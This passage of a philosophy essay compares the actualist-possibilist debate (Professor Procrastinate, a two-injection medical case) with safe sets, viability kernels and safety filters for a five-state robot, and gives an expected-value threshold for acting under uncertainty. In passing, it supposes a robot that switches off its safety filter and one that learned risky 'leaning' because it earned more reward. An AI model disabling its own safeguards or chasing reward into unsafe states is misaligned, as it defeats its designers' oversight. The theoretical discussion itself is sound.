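None of these philosophers discusses safe sets, but the five-state robot can face a choice like Procrastinate's. Suppose it is on the Floor, has no filter and runs the policy (work, lean). Its designer's first choice is for it to work and then retreat, the second is for it to dock, and the last is for it to fall. Working is like accepting the invitation, retreating is like writing the review, and docking is like declining.

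A possibilist would say that the robot may safely go to the Edge because it could retreat from there, which is also why the Edge is in the viability kernel. An actualist would say that the robot should dock because it will lean if it reaches the Edge, which is also why the Edge is outside the safe set of (work, lean). As in Procrastinate's case, one question is whether a good continuation exists, and the other is whether the agent will follow it.

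A filter that replaces leaning with retreating makes the answers agree, because the robot can then work without falling. Procrastinate could similarly bind himself by accepting the invitation and arranging for a colleague to sit with him until he finishes the review. If the arrangement works, accepting ensures that he finishes, and he ought to accept on all four views. But accepting doesn't ensure this if he can cancel the arrangement and would do so when the day came. A robot that can switch off its filter has the same problem.

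None of the four views corresponds to the invariance kernel. A matching view would forbid Procrastinate from accepting whenever he could fail to write, even if he was certain to write. Since people can nearly always do wrong later, it would forbid almost everything.

### Where the comparison fails

Possibilists ask for the best course of action, whereas the viability kernel requires only that failure remain avoidable. Docking and working are both viable from the Floor, so the kernel provides no reason to prefer working. A designer who wants the robot to work has to add a reward or an instruction.

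Professor Procrastinate is also deciding what he will do, while a designer is predicting what another agent will do. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that people should plan around a future event if their decisions cannot affect it, whether or not it is certain. A person with a 30 percent chance of developing an incurable genetic illness should plan around that chance. But someone who is certain to marry their partner still has to decide to marry them, because the marriage depends on that decision.

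By this test, Procrastinate's prediction looks like an evasion if he treats his laziness like the weather, since whether he writes the review is up to him. A designer who predicts that a robot will lean is not excusing their own conduct, so the objection that actualism lets people off too easily has little force against policy-relative safe sets. It can still apply to a designer who could change the robot's program. An engineer who could remove leaning with a small software update, but keeps the robot in its dock because "it would only lean", is planning around something that depends on their own decision.

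Weakness of will also describes the robot's problem poorly. Procrastinate fails to do what he has good reason to do, whereas a robot that has learned to lean because leaning earns more reward is following its training.

A designer's main difficulty is usually uncertainty. The debate about Procrastinate normally assumes that there is a fact about what he would do and includes that fact in the story. *Probabilism* rejects this assumption on the grounds that free choice requires an open future, and replaces the fact with a probability. Let p be the probability that Stella would give the second injection after the first. Let b be how much better a cure is than no treatment, and c how much worse the first injection alone is than no treatment. If she maximises expected value, she should start when

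p b > (1 − p) c, or equivalently p > c/(b + c)

If b and c are both 10, she should start when p is above 50 percent. If the first injection alone would kill a patient who is only mildly ill, b might be 10 and c 90, and p would have to exceed 90 percent. If the patient will die tomorrow without a cure, b might be 90 and c 10, and p would only have to exceed 10 percent. *Probabilism* uses cases like these to explain why both views can seem right. People tend to agree with actualists when starting and then stopping would be disastrous, and with possibilists when there is little to lose.

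The designer can use this calculation even if the robot's program determines exactly what it will do, because p can stand for the designer's uncertainty about what that is. But the calculation requires an estimate of p, and test runs of an earlier program may be little help in estimating it for a replacement. Without an estimate, the designer can still check whether the robot is able to retreat and install a filter that makes it retreat.
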